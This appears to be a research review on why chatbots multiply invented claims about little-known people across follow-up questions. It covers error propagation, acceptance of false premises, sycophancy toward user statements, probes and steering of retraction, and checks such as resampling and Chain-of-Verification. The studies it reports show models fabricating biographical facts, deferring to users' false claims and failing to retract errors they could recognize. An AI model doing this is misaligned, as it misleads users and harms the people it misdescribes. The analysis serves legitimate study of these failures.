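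Snowballing would also be hard to show in Tarrowby's case because, by definition, the model has to reject the false claim in a fresh session. Asked whether Professor Harle supervised her thesis, the model might answer "no", but that could be another guess. It might also answer that it has no information about her, which doesn't show that it could have recognized the claim as false. The questions about senators avoided this problem because the models had often learned where the senators studied.

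Current reasoning models are probably less likely than the models of 2023 to stick to a claim because they made it, but they can still do so. Reasoning before answering eliminated the senator errors, and the reasoning models Tsui tested corrected their own text about as well as the user's. But o1-preview still favoured answers it could see, and Khullar and colleagues found no consistent improvement when models reasoned for longer. Reasoning can't supply missing facts about Tarrowby, but it might let a model notice that it had no basis for the doctorate. None of these experiments tested whether models do that for a real person.

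## Can the falsehoods multiply without any commitment?

A model could produce an invented biography that grew with every question even if it gave its own earlier words no special weight. It would only have to lack the facts and keep answering. The best evidence for this explanation comes from biographies of real people, but the model wrote each one in a single answer, without follow-up questions.

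### Longer biographies of the same people

For *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people, at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They checked each atomic fact against Wikipedia, then searched Google for any fact that Wikipedia didn't support. Factual precision fell from about 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at around 500.

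These averages understate the problem, because a long biography also includes the easy facts. Suppose a 500-word biography contained everything in the 100-word one and had the same number of facts per word throughout. The extra 400 words would then have a precision of (5 × 90.5 − 94.5) / 4, or 89.5%. Errors would be almost twice as common there as in the first 100 words.

Zhao and colleagues tested whether early errors were causing later ones by marking each fact as right or wrong and calculating how strongly errors correlated with errors up to eight facts later. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring facts and close to zero for facts further apart. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave a similar result, and Llama-3.1-8B's correlation for neighbouring facts was 0.18.

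Even a correlation of 0.1 matters when errors are rare. If 9% of facts are wrong, a fact has about an 18% chance of being wrong after an error and an 8% chance after a correct fact. But the effect disappears one fact later, so errors don't build up. Some of the correlation may not come from one error influencing the next, because a single bad sentence often splits into several neighbouring atomic facts.

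They also had a model insert a small error into the first sentence of each biography, then asked GPT-4o to continue from either the original or the altered sentence. The table gives the factual precision of each part.

| Part of the biography | Original first sentence | Falsified first sentence |
|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 97.08% | 82.95% |
| Second sentence | 92.01% | 91.50% |
| Everything after the first sentence | 90.79% | 91.17% |

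Precision was slightly higher in the last row, whereas accumulating errors should have lowered it. The increase may be because GPT-4o wrote fewer facts after a falsified sentence (58.6 on average, compared with 60.4).

The length of the text made little difference by itself. GPT-4o wrote about a person's early life and then wrote 200 words about their career. Extending the first section from about 100 words to about 400 lowered the precision of the second only from 92.50% to 92.26%.

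The remaining explanation was facts exhaustion. Zhao and colleagues compared 400-word answers about one topic, such as early life, with 400-word answers divided equally between two. They combined the answers so that both conditions covered the same topics at the same total length. Precision was 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points higher when each answer covered two topics. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.49% to 85.35%. A model that needs to write only 200 words about someone's early life can presumably stop before it runs out of things it knows.

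One of the people was Nisar Ahmad Kakru, an Indian judge. The three shortest biographies said he joined the Jammu and Kashmir High Court in 1997. The 400-word version gave an exact date, 7 March 1994, and the 500-word version gave a different one, 7 July 2000. At most one of these can be right. GPT-4o wrote each biography separately, so the false dates didn't come from trying to stay consistent with an earlier answer.

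### What the biographies couldn't detect

These results are strong evidence that a biography can become less accurate without error propagation, but much weaker evidence that commitment plays no part in conversations.

The instructions for falsifying the first sentence were to make small changes that left its main point intact. In one example, Harrison Ford's birth date changed from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943. Nothing in his film career depends on that date, so there was little reason for the rest of the biography to change.

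The falsified sentence also appeared in the user's message, as text for GPT-4o to complete rather than as the model's own claim, so this experiment couldn't have measured commitment.

GPT-4o also already had plenty of information about many of these people. One was Mike Trivisonno, a Cleveland radio host whom the falsified sentence placed in Cincinnati. The continuation put his show on a Cleveland station and ended by calling him a Cleveland icon. GPT-4o contradicted the false sentence without comment, which kept later sentences accurate. A model writing about Tarrowby couldn't switch back to Leeds in the same way, because it wouldn't have the information that she had studied there.

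Only the correlations came from more than one model. The other experiments all used a version of GPT-4o from 2024.

A larger number of errors can make later facts less accurate even if those facts don't depend on the errors. In *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026) had models convert long DNA sequences by swapping A with T and C with G. Each part of the answer depends only on the matching part of the prompt. They altered earlier parts of a model's unfinished answer and had the model regenerate a later part. Adding errors to the earlier parts made the regenerated part less likely to be right. Correcting mistakes helped, but by less. The overall share of errors mattered about twice as much as errors in the ten most recent items.

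This resembles the effect of planted errors in running totals, where models seemed to continue a pattern of mistakes. It may also explain why Zhao and colleagues found so little, since they usually changed only about one detail in a biography of about sixty facts. In the Tarrowby conversation, five of the seven facts are false. The DNA task is otherwise a poor match for a biography, because the prompt contains everything the model needs.

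*The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) also seems to provide evidence for error propagation. When a question asked for several facts at once, accuracy rose from a baseline of 30% to 57% after four correct facts in a row. But a model may get several facts right in a row just because the subject is well known. The correlations in GPT-4o's biographies largely avoid this problem, because the calculation compares each fact with the average for the same biography.

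### Questions with no true answer

Suppose a chatbot has invented a job for Tarrowby at a law firm in Manchester, and the user asks, "When did she leave the firm?" Any year the chatbot gives will be false, however much accurate information it has about her career, because she never worked there. It can avoid another falsehood only by denying that she worked there or declining to give a date.

But "Where was she born?" has a true answer that doesn't depend on the invented job, and the chatbot might know or guess it. A follow-up question is dependent if any specific answer to it has to assume the false claim, and independent if it has a true answer regardless of that claim.

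This distinction resolves most of the apparent conflict between the biographies and the senator questions. Harrison Ford's films don't depend on his birth date, so changing the date caused no further errors. In the senator questions, the name depended on the first answer, and once GPT-4 had said "Yes", it had no correct name to give. The same model could easily show both results.

It also suggests that conversations are riskier than single answers. In a single answer, the model can move from a shaky claim to one it can get right, as GPT-4o did with Cleveland. In a conversation, users choose the next topic. They tend to ask about what they have just read, and each false answer gives them more to ask about.

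None of this requires commitment. The model only has to answer the question as asked, which is what users normally want.

### How often models reject a false premise

The number of false answers that follow depends on how often the model objects to the question. Sathyanathan and colleagues tested five wordings of each claim. One of the false claims was that the Great Sphinx lies east of the Nile. The table gives the percentage of false claims that each of three models rejected with reasoning switched on.

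| The user... | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | GPT-OSS 20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 84.0 | 79.2 | 78.8 |
| Mentions the claim and asks for more about it | 79.2 | 71.1 | 68.7 |
| Treats it as established and asks for evidence | 76.4 | 66.7 | 63.4 |
| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 70.3 | 61.4 | 50.2 |
| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8 | 63.3 | 29.6 |

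An ordinary follow-up is probably closest to the second row, where the rejection rate was 5 to 10 points lower than for a neutral question. Frederick Riehl's request for the entire complaint against Mark Walters was more like the last two rows. The insistent wordings also raised Gemini's accuracy on true claims from 80.3% to 91.4%. It seems to have become more agreeable whether or not the user was right.

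Ordinary work requests can have a larger effect. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims. The models corrected 80% to 99% of the claims when they were presented alone. The researchers then placed the same claims inside routine tasks that specified the output and discouraged extra comments. In these tasks, Qwen3.5-Plus failed to correct 19% of the claims it had corrected before, and GPT-5.1 failed to correct 90%. Asking a chatbot to write a speaker introduction that mentions Tarrowby's doctorate would be a similar request.

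Those figures probably overstate the rate in everyday use. The researchers tried up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and apparently counted a claim as let through if any version succeeded in getting it past the model. Because the instructions ruled out comments, a model could also fail partly by following them.

Newer models still accept many false claims, but the rate varies a lot between models. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models on multiple-choice questions. They added a statement supporting a wrong answer and varied only its source. The models followed the statement more often when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party, and most often when it came from an apparently credible source. It made little difference whether the user would see the answer, so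 a tendency to please the reader doesn't fully explain the results.

In a further test, half the statements supported the right answer to a question the model had answered wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's position 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. But Opus 5 also accepted the same positions from trustworthy sources much less often than Sonnet 5 did (27% against 98%). A model like Opus 5 might not believe that someone has a doctorate just because the user mentioned it, but it might also reject the user's correction.

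Most of these tests use claims that the model can recognize as false. *MultiHoax* (2025) notes that newer models easily handle the false-premise questions that earlier ones failed, so it uses subtler questions with several steps. A question about Tarrowby's thesis would be subtler still, because many judges have written a thesis and a model with no record of her education has no information that contradicts the premise. Models would probably reject this premise less often than the premises in the table, unless they objected to premises because they lacked information about them.

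The user's apparent approval doesn't help either. When Tran told models that their wrong trivia answers were correct and asked them to answer again, they almost never switched to the right answer. Further tests on four models used errors that remained after the question was repeated once. Whatever the user said, the models corrected fewer than 15% of these errors unless the user supplied an answer. Retracting a claim is easier than correcting it, though, because retraction doesn't require the right answer.

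There is some evidence that models retract more readily than this suggests. The models that wavered after wrong trivia answers in *Beyond In-Domain Detection* did so even when the next prompt was as bland as "Great! Continue." Unlike a question about a supervisor, such a prompt doesn't require a specific detail, so the model has more room to reconsider.

### Five questions about one false claim

A simple calculation shows how the number of falsehoods can grow while the model's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a chatbot has invented a job, and the user asks up to five dependent questions about it. Each time, the chatbot either retracts the job, with probability *r*, or gives a specific false answer. A retraction ends the sequence. The average number of further false answers is

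$$(1-r) + (1-r)^2 + \dots + (1-r)^5 = \frac{(1-r)\left(1-(1-r)^5\right)}{r}$$

| Chance of retraction at each question | False answers after one question | After three | After five | Chance of no retraction in five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 2.44 | 3.69 | 59% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.73 | 2.29 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 3% |

If the chatbot has a 10% chance of retracting its claim at each follow-up question, it has a 90% chance of answering the first one falsely. If it reaches the fifth without retracting, the chance is still 90%. Over the five questions, it gives about 3.7 further false answers on average. The user would see one false claim turn into four or five, and might reasonably think the chatbot was becoming more committed to the original claim.

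Commitment would instead make *r* fall as the conversation went on. Suppose the chance of retraction starts at 0.5 and halves after each false answer. The average number of falsehoods after five questions is then about 1.8, nearly twice the figure for a constant 0.5 but only half the figure for a constant 0.1. A model that becomes steadily more committed can therefore produce fewer falsehoods than one that shows no commitment but rarely retracts, so the number of falsehoods alone can't show whether a model is becoming committed.

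In real conversations, a chatbot can say that it has no date for the job without withdrawing the job, which lowers the count of falsehoods. A retraction may also not last, as Robby Starbuck alleges about Gemma. And it isn't clear whether *r* stays constant. The image conversations that Jiang and colleagues tested suggest that it may fall for some models, although the type of question also changed from turn to turn.

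### An experiment that could separate the explanations

A better test would keep the person and the false claim the same and vary the rest of the conversation. Researchers could recruit people with little online presence who were willing to check claims about themselves. They would switch off web search and question a model about each person until it invented something checkable, such as a doctorate. Then they would copy the conversation and change what the model could see.

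In one version, the doctorate would appear in the model's own answer. In another, the same sentence would appear in the user's message. In a third, it would appear in neither. Each version would end with one of two questions:

- "Who supervised Ilse Tarrowby's doctoral thesis?"
- "Did Ilse Tarrowby write a doctoral thesis, and if so, who supervised it?"

This makes six combinations. The explanations predict different patterns:

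| Explanation | When the model should invent a supervisor |
|---|---|
| Missing knowledge alone | About equally often in all six combinations |
| Accommodation | More often after the question that presupposes a thesis, even if the doctorate appears nowhere earlier |
| Commitment | More often if the doctorate is in the model's answer than if it is in the user's message, even after the neutral question |

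More than one explanation could be right, and the sizes of the differences would show how much each contributes. Suppose the model invented a supervisor 60% of the time when a new conversation opened with the presupposing question, and 65% of the time when its own claim about the doctorate was also visible. Commitment would then explain little of the problem, because most of it would arise without any earlier answer.

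Researchers should also ask an independent question, such as where Tarrowby was born, after each version of the conversation. If a visible false claim made that answer less accurate too, the model might be continuing a pattern of errors, as in the DNA task. Researchers should score retractions, refusals and new false claims separately, because a model that says "I have no information about her supervisor" has neither invented a supervisor nor withdrawn the doctorate.

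The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. It would take about 390 conversations per combination, or roughly 2,300 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 60% at the usual significance level. The conversations should cover many people, because repeated answers about one person are likely to resemble each other.

Parts of this design already exist. Kumaran and colleagues varied the visibility and authorship of the earlier answer, and Sathyanathan and colleagues varied the wording of the question. Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a false claim, including in follow-up messages, but the model was not one of the sources. Nobody seems to have combined these for real people. Finding participants might be the hardest part, since each would have to read dozens of invented claims about their own life.

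## What inside the model decides whether it takes a claim back?

The number of false answers a model gives to a string of dependent questions depends heavily on how likely it is to retract at each one. Researchers have begun to study what determines that likelihood by reading and altering models' activations. Yang and Jia (2025) did this with questions about real people, recording whether small open models immediately took back their wrong answers.

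### Wrong answers the model could have recognized

Some of their questions asked for somebody with a particular profession and birthplace, such as a politician born in New York City. The rest named a celebrity's parent and asked for a child, as in "Name a child of Joe Jackson." Models answer this second type less reliably than questions that name the child and ask for the parent. For example, they can often name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son when given her name.

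Yang and Jia kept only the wrong answers that the model contradicted when asked about them separately. Suppose a model names Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City, but in a fresh session correctly answers that she was born in Chicago. Yang and Jia would put the question and the wrong answer back in the transcript and let the model continue from the end of her name. It could stop there, add more about her, or state that she didn't fit the question.

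A larger language model judged whether each continuation was a retraction, and it agreed with a human reader on 77 of 80 samples. The standard was fairly generous. One example given to guide the judge describes Guus Hiddink as a football manager born in Sydney, then says that he was born in Melbourne and that Melbourne is near Sydney. This counts as a retraction even though the correction is also false, since Hiddink was born in the Netherlands.

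The test also included right answers, to catch models that retract too readily. Two measures summarize the results:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all wrong answers}} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{wrong answers retracted}}{\text{all answers retracted}}$$

| Model | Question type | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Birthplace | 90.1% | 25.8% |
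| Llama 3.1 8B | Parent | 77.2% | 14.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Birthplace | 88.2% | 11.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Parent | 96.7% | 2.9% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Birthplace | 98.8% | 13.2% |
| Olmo 2 7B | Parent | 88.2% | 1.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Birthplace | 91.3% | 53.0% |

The first row works out to 155 of 601 wrong answers retracted, and 17 of 601 right ones. So when these models retract an answer, it is usually wrong, but they don't retract most of their wrong answers. Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the model had contradicted every one of these errors in another session.

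The rates also depend on the wording of the question. The smaller Llama's recall on birthplaces was 26% when the question began "Name a...", 46% when it began "Can you name...", and 6% when it ended with "Just name one." Asking for a short answer presumably makes the model less likely to add anything, including a correction.

### Reading the model's assessment

To find out what separated the retracted errors from the others, Yang and Jia trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. They trained it on right and wrong answers to unrelated questions, with no examples of retraction. The probe scores how closely the activations for a new answer resemble those for right answers.

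The probe's scores predicted retraction better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. Errors the model didn't retract tended to score like right answers, while errors it later retracted tended to score like wrong ones. Yang and Jia call this reading the model's "momentary belief", but "assessment" may be a safer word, since the probe only shows that the activations resemble those for right answers.

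The assessment can evidently differ from what the same model says in a fresh session, possibly because the separate question is directly about Clinton's birthplace, while a request for a New York politician may bring up her name because she was a senator for the state. Yang and Jia didn't compare the model's own answers with the same answers given by a user, so their results don't show whether an error looks right because the model produced it or just because it is plausible.

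The model's ordinary uncertainty barely predicted whether it would retract an answer. Yang and Jia tried three measures of uncertainty, including how evenly the model spread its probability over possible words and how often it gave the same answer when they repeated the question. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, these scored between 0.505 and 0.533. Apparently, an answer can be a weak guess without registering as false inside the model. In a case like Ilse Tarrowby's, "Bristol" may have started with a probability of only 15%, but that low probability may do little to make the model retract it.

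### Pushing the assessment up or down

The probe shows only a correlation, so Yang and Jia also changed the assessment directly by steering. They took the average activations for right answers and subtracted the average for wrong ones, which gives a direction *v* in the model's internal space. They then added or subtracted this direction at the last token of the model's answer, in a band of layers:

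$$h' = h \pm \alpha v$$

Here *h* is the original activation and α sets the strength of the push. Subtracting *v* makes the rest of the model treat the answer as more false, and adding *v* does the opposite.

Subtracting raised recall to between 70% and 93% for the three smaller models on both types of question, while adding lowered it to below 3% in every case. This is strong evidence that the assessment affects retraction rather than merely correlating with it.

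It isn't a way to make a model accurate, though. With the "false" push, the smaller Llama retracted 93% of its wrong answers about birthplaces but also 87% of its right ones. (Yang and Jia did try a more selective version, in which a separate probe first guessed whether each answer was correct. Recall then rose from 26% to 74% while precision fell only from 90% to 81%.)

The steering direction taken from unrelated questions seems to capture something more general than a habit of wording, such as a stock phrase of denial. To check this, Yang and Jia built another direction from the model's actual retractions on birthplace questions. On questions about parents, this direction reached 66% recall, compared with 77% for the one from unrelated questions. On birthplace questions, more than half of the retractions the birthplace direction produced were odd phrases that turned the answer into somebody's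 friend, son or teammate.

### How the assessment changes what comes next

Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing after it answers. Llama stopped immediately after its answer on 74% of birthplace questions. Steering it towards "false" reduced this to 0.2%, and steering it towards "true" raised it to 99%. A model that keeps writing often adds the person's birthplace or profession, which may expose the mistake.

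But stopping early can't be the whole problem. Qwen stopped right after its answer only 0.3% of the time, yet it retracted just 11% of its errors. Yang and Jia also forced Llama to continue by adding the word "is" after the name. Recall on birthplace questions rose from 26% to 57%, similar to how the word "Wait" helped in Tsui's experiments, but recall on questions about parents didn't improve. Even after the forced "is", steering could raise recall on birthplaces to 97% or lower it to 32%.

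The other part of the effect works through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it writes new ones. Attention has weights, which set how much each earlier token contributes, and values, which are the content it contributes. Steering towards "false" made the model attend slightly more to its answer. To see whether the weights or the values mattered, Yang and Jia copied each separately from a steered run into an ordinary one. For Llama, copying the weights of the most affected components raised recall on birthplaces only from 57% to 59%, while copying the values raised it to 98%. Later tokens gave "Hillary Clinton" about as much weight as before, but the content they drew from it had changed.

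On questions about parents, copying the values brought recall to only 56%, compared with 82% for full steering, so the values don't account for all of steering's effect. The details also differed between models. Olmo, for example, needed steering in later layers, and the steering had to be much stronger once the researchers had added "is".

### What fine-tuning changed

Yang and Jia then trained the models on examples in which "is the correct answer" followed each right answer and "is not the correct answer" followed each wrong one. Llama's recall rose from 26% to 85% on birthplaces and from 15% to 90% on parents. Qwen and Olmo, trained only on birthplaces, reached 79% and 85%.

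Fine-tuning seems to have improved how the models assess their answers, as well as teaching them new phrases, and to have left the link between assessment and retraction in place. The original probe distinguished right answers from wrong ones better in the fine-tuned models than it had before. The original steering directions also still worked. Steering the fine-tuned Llama towards "false" made it reject every wrong answer about birthplaces, and steering it towards "true" reduced the share it rejected to 28%.

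Llama also rejected more right answers about birthplaces (142 of 601, up from 17), and its precision fell from 90% to 78%. The test questions were the same type as the training questions, so these gains might not carry over to conversations about somebody's career.

They might not carry over to people like Tarrowby either, because the model could contradict every error in the test. In her case, training would help only if the model learned to treat an unsupported answer as doubtful, which is different from recognizing a false one.

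### Checking an answer after giving it

Yang and Jia measured only unprompted retraction. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, asked a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, to check its own answers to about 7,200 trivia questions, 75.5% of which it had answered correctly. It confirmed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones.

Kumaran and colleagues ask how a model could detect its own mistakes. They had Gemma pick the most probable token at every step, so a model that evaluated its answer by those same probabilities would always favour what it had just written. Detecting an error therefore requires a partly separate evaluation. They compare this to how people who can't recall a name may still recognize that a suggested one is wrong.

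Their results fit this account. Among Gemma's wrong answers, the probabilities of the words it had written predicted which errors it would catch no better than chance. Its stated confidence predicted this fairly well, and its activations at the line break just after the answer did so even better. These activations exist before the model has read the instruction to check, so it seems to evaluate an answer as soon as the answer is complete.

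To test whether this evaluation matters, the researchers scrambled the answer inside the model, which almost eliminated its ability to tell right answers from wrong. Restoring the normal activations at the line break alone recovered about three-quarters of that ability. Erasing only the line break had no effect, apparently because the last token of the answer carries much of the same information. Yang and Jia applied their steering at that token, so the two experiments may well be altering the same thing.

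Gemma detected its errors much more reliably than it corrected them. When it flagged a wrong answer, it changed the answer 97% of the time, but only about a third of the new answers were right.

### A mathematical theory of missed errors

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a very different explanation for the blind spot Tsui measured, in which models correct an error in the user's text but overlook the same error in their own.

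Their theory treats an error as a small disturbance in the model's activations and follows it from token to token. If *h*ₜ is the activation at step *t*, the effect of one step on a small disturbance is the matrix of derivatives *J*ₜ, and the effect of all *T* steps is the product

$$F = J_T J_{T-1} \cdots J_1, \qquad J_t = \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}$$

The important quantity is the spectral radius ρ(*F*), the size of the largest eigenvalue of *F*. It works like the gain on a microphone placed near its own loudspeaker. Ten repetitions of *F* make a disturbance in the worst direction about six times larger if ρ is 1.2, and shrink it to about a tenth of its size if ρ is 0.8. Petrova and Vejsiu state as a theorem that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1.

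The mathematics shows that repeated disturbances grow when ρ is above 1 and fade when it is below. But using this to explain the blind spot requires two assumptions. The first is that a model can't detect an error that has grown. The proof doesn't justify this, and a larger disturbance might be easier to detect. The second is that the user's errors aren't amplified because they arrive as fixed tokens. In a conversation, however, the chatbot's earlier answers are also fixed tokens by the time it reads them again. The theory therefore assumes the difference between the model's errors and other people's that it is supposed to explain.

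A second theorem covers prompts such as "Wait". It says that a word triggers self-correction if its relative effect on the activations, κ, is large enough:

$$\kappa > \frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}$$

The derivation shows that κ must be *below* this value, but the theorem states the opposite. When ρ is above 1, the threshold is negative, so any word would pass. Petrova and Vejsiu acknowledge that it is "vacuous" in that range, which is also where they say the blind spot occurs. They explain why "Wait" works using a ρ of 0.95, at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

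They also report measuring values of ρ above 1 and blind spots of 64.2% and 61.5% in two conventionally trained models, and values below 1 and blind spots of 9.8% and 7.4% in two reasoning models. This is the predicted pattern, but the two pairs differ in many other ways. The four rates also average about 36%, which is hard to reconcile with the 64.5% the paper's main results give for untreated models, which is Tsui's published average. Kumaran and colleagues' account has much better support, although it explains more about how models catch errors than about why authorship matters.

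### When the model reasons first

Many current models reason before answering, but none of Yang and Jia's did. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) examines what three reasoning models do each time their reasoning reaches a possible answer to a maths, science or general knowledge question.

The models proposed an answer 6 to 10 times per question on average, but in 84–89% of runs they proposed the same answer every time. Much of the apparent checking therefore did not change the answer, although some of those answers were already right.

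Cheng and colleagues derived a direction in the models' activations from the confidence that the models stated at these points. Pushing activations towards high confidence after a proposal led to about four fewer new proposals, and pushing towards low confidence led to nearly five more. This resembles Yang and Jia's result, but with "Wait" and "But" in the reasoning instead of a retraction. In one of the three models, however, the natural level of this signal didn't correlate with whether the model settled on its answer.

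A model that changes its answer while reasoning hasn't retracted anything, because it hasn't yet given the user an answer. If it catches an invented doctorate then, the user never sees the claim. But a model with no information about Tarrowby could reconsider "Bristol" eight times and still give it as the answer.

A signal of error doesn't always help a model get the right answer. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026), a probe on a small Qwen model accurately distinguished correct maths solutions from incorrect ones, though the model's stated confidence hardly differed between them (4.87 out of 5 for correct solutions and 4.55 for incorrect ones). Yet steering the model away from the "error" direction improved accuracy by at most four percentage points, and copying in activations from a correct solution lowered accuracy or left it unchanged.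 Even asking the model to retry only the solutions that were actually wrong raised accuracy by just one point.

Yuan and colleagues measured whether the model reached the right answer, which a retraction doesn't require, so their result need not contradict Yang and Jia's. Yang and Jia also steered the model on 188 incorrect maths solutions, and 38% of them then ended correctly. However, they had used GPT-4.1 to find where each solution first went wrong, and steering in the opposite direction also corrected 18%, so some of the gain probably came from disturbing the model where the error began.

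The philosophy paper *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (2026) argues that information about a model's errors can be present in the model, and sometimes influence what it does, without being available when the model assesses itself. If so, a chatbot that insists it is sure about Tarrowby's doctorate may contain some sign that the claim is unfounded, but asking the chatbot won't necessarily reveal it.

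### What more turns might do

Yang and Jia studied only the words immediately after an answer. When a user later asks who supervised the thesis, the model processes the claim about a doctorate again, together with a question that presupposes it, and its assessment of the claim may change.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, found that such changes can be large. They trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers to simple yes-or-no questions, then applied it at successive points in longer conversations. In one conversation, the model makes mystical claims about chakras and eventually calls itself a god. By the end, the probe scored false answers about chakras as more factual than true ones. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to zero, while its accuracy on general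 science questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

This conversation was a script that the researchers replayed as though Gemma had written it, and replaying it was enough to change the readings. The readings changed much less after scripts in which the model answers a request for a science fiction story. In a scripted debate between two copies of a model, the readings switched back and forth depending on which side was speaking. Lampinen and colleagues therefore think the model is adapting to a role, not acquiring a new belief.

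An invented biography might have a similar effect. After a chatbot has answered four questions as a knowledgeable source on Tarrowby's career, the model could internally represent "She has a doctorate" as more factual than it did at first, which would make a retraction less likely with each answer. But the experiment included few conversations, most of which involved role-play, and the model often had the correct information at the start.

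The changes also make the question harder to study. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering in the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, so a probe or direction that works just after the first answer may be misleading by the fifth. To track the model's assessment of Tarrowby's doctorate, researchers would have to check their probe at every turn, using claims about her they already knew to be true or false.

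## What can be done at answer time, without retraining?

Without retraining the model, developers can hide its earlier answers from it, add automatic checks or change how it picks each word. Ordinary users can't steer a chatbot's activations or insert "Wait" into its unfinished answer, but they can ask the same question in several conversations.

### Asking again in fresh sessions

Once a chatbot has written that Ilse Tarrowby studied at Bristol, its later answers will probably fit that claim, because the model rereads it and the user's questions assume it. So five consistent answers about her time there are not five separate pieces of evidence. When the user asks where she studied in several fresh sessions, the model will usually name the same university each time if it learned the fact in training, but its answers should vary if it is guessing.

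Suppose again that the model gives Bristol a probability of 15%, Durham 12% and Leeds 10%, and spreads the other 63% evenly over 30 universities. Two fresh sessions would agree only about 6% of the time. A user who asked ten times might get Bristol twice and eight other universities once each. Even if Leeds, the right answer, were one of the eight, nothing would distinguish it from the others, so the check can show that Bristol was a guess but not where she studied.

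The user might decide to trust an answer only if at least six of the ten sessions give it. If each session gives the answer with probability *p*, the chance that it passes is

$$\sum_{k=6}^{10} \binom{10}{k} p^k (1-p)^{10-k}$$

Bristol, which the model gives in 15% of sessions, would pass about 0.1% of the time. An answer that the model gives in 90% of sessions would pass 99.8% of the time, whether it is true or false, because the formula depends only on how consistent the answers are.

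*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) calls these consistent errors "stubborn" hallucinations and notes that checks based on disagreement can't catch them. An accusation that many websites repeat could become such an error. In Keene v. Google, the false statements allegedly recurred across separate searches, so asking again would have made them look more reliable.

The wording of the question also matters. "Where did Ilse Tarrowby study?" is a fair test, but "What did she study at Bristol?" puts Bristol into all ten sessions. Regenerating an answer in the original conversation has a similar problem. It might show that Professor Harle was a guess, but the doctorate would still look reliable, because every new answer would start from a transcript that mentions it.

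In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that false claims in long answers are harder to detect when they follow other false claims. The study measured semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and calculates how widely they spread. In four Qwen3 models, entropy was 28–34% lower for false claims that came straight after another false claim than for the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common as the first ones. Resampling may therefore be least likely to flag details like Professor Harle.

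### Automating the check

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, turned this idea into an automatic test. They had GPT-3 write 238 Wikipedia-style passages, mostly about people, and found by hand that 73% of the 1,908 sentences contained errors. They then generated 20 more passages from each prompt and had ChatGPT judge whether each new passage supported each original sentence. The sentence's score is

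$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_n$$

where *N* is the number of new passages, and *x*ₙ is 0 if passage *n* supports the sentence, 1 if it doesn't and 0.5 if the judge's answer is unclear. In the ten-session example, "She studied at Bristol" would score 0.8, and "She is a judge" would probably score zero.

The detection score is higher when a method catches more false sentences and flags fewer true ones. The method scored 93.4 out of 100, compared with 73.0 for random flagging, which scored that high because most of the sentences were wrong. In a harder test, the method had to find the completely false sentences in passages that were at least partly true, which is closer to a biography that combines a real job with an invented doctorate. It scored 53.2, against 29.7 for random flagging. Comparing the sentences with the opening of the real Wikipedia article instead of the new passages raised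 this to 65.3.

Manakul and colleagues avoided very obscure subjects, so their results may not apply to someone like Tarrowby. The method can also penalize true details. If the original passage correctly says that a judge plays the cello, but only one of the 20 new passages mentions it, the sentence will look as doubtful as an invention.

In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had Llama 65B, an early open model from Meta, write a biography, list questions to check its claims, answer them and then revise the biography. They varied whether the model could see the draft while answering, and whether it then explicitly compared each answer with the draft. The table gives their results, with approximate numbers of supported and unsupported facts calculated from the averages.

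| Version | Factual precision | Facts per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | 55.9% | 16.6 | 9.3 | 7.3 |
| Draft visible during checks | 60.8% | 12.8 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Draft hidden during checks | 63.7% | 11.7 | 7.5 | 4.2 |
| Draft hidden, then explicit comparison | 71.4% | 12.3 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

Hiding the draft added 2.9 percentage points, which fits the evidence that models tend to repeat claims already in their context. The explicit comparison added 7.7 points. Much of the benefit seems to have come from checking the draft against the later answers for conflicts, rather than from keeping the draft from influencing those answers.

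The method works best when the model has information that its draft didn't use. When Llama listed people with a given profession and birthplace, only about 17% of the names were right, but it answered about 70% of the individual checking questions correctly. A model writing about Tarrowby would have no such information. A system with web search still did better than Chain-of-Verification on very rare facts.

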